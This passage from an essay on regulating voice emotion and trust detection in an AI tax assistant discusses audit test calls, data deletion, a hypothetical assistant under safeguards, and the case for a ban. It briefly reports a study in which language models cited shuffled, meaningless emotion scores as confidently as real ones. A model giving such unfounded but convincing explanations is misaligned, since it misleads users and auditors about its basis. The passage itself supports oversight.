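Deletion protects users but removes evidence. Koch and colleagues kept no audio, so they couldn't check whether participants had read the sentences correctly. If the tax company kept nothing, a customer who believed the assistant had talked them into a bad deduction couldn't show how it had responded to their voice. The company also couldn't calculate error rates for real calls or notice that an update had made the detector worse. The EU's high-risk rules will require some logs once they apply.

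Auditors can replace some of this evidence by making their own calls from ordinary accounts. If an assistant breaks a rule in 1% of calls, 300 test calls have a 95% chance of including at least one violation. Volunteers could rate their trust after each answer and let auditors keep the recordings, so that auditors could calculate error rates for different groups. For other customers, the company could keep anonymous totals, such as how often the estimate was "unknown". The phone could also store a short record, such as "gave the longer explanation after answer 3", which the user would control and could attach to a complaint.

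Auditors shouldn't accept a convincing explanation as proof that an estimate is right. Mak and colleagues shuffled the emotion scores in their interview so they no longer matched the speech. Their language models still answered every question and cited the shuffled scores about as often as the real ones.

### The tax assistant under these limits

No published trust detector would pass the validation test, so the company couldn't turn the feature on today. Suppose a later detector passes and the company uses it in its phone app. A user asks whether a payment is deductible, hears that it is, and slowly says "Okay, good". The app has only a few seconds of speech, so the result is "unknown". The assistant tells the user, as it tells everyone, that it gets about one in five of these questions wrong, and asks, "Shall I show you the rule, or go on?"

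Half an hour later, the same user is preparing a tax return and has spoken for two minutes. Their last ten replies were noticeably slower than their first few, so the phone chooses the longer of two explanations from the server. The assistant doesn't change its voice or offer a paid review. Before filing the return, it asks the user to check a doubtful deduction, as it would for someone who sounded delighted. When the session ends, the app deletes the audio, the baseline and the estimate.

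### A ban or looser rules

A ban may seem simpler if all these safeguards only lengthen a few explanations. Katirai reports that the campaign group ARTICLE 19 wants to ban emotion recognition, and describes a dilemma that supports its position. A system that works may reveal feelings people want to keep private, while one that doesn't may lead to false conclusions about them. A ban on trust detectors would also spare auditors from checking eleven limits. The company would lose little that anyone has shown to be useful, since it could still ask users whether they want an explanation.

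A ban is hardest to apply to speech-native models. A ban on trust scores alone wouldn't affect them, while a ban on any response to tone would stop an assistant from slowing down for a caller who was crying. Bland warns that listing prohibited uses can create loopholes. A broad ban could also stop researchers from finding out whether voice sensing helps in urgent situations.

Supporters of looser rules could point to Mohammad's view that machines need some ability to recognise emotion to treat people respectfully. In IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?*, Bland notes that limits on intimate data could hold back accessibility, business and innovation. For example, deleting every recording would slow work on detectors for people with unusual speech, because those detectors need more data. An anxious customer might also want an assistant with a warmer voice and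 be happy to have a baseline of their own voice kept for years.

Some of the limits could reasonably loosen as evidence improves. The company wouldn't need to wait for 60 seconds of speech if a detector proved accurate with 20, and informed users could donate recordings for research. But better accuracy is no reason to relax the limit on sales, because a more accurate detector would make the company better at finding customers whose hesitation it could exploit.
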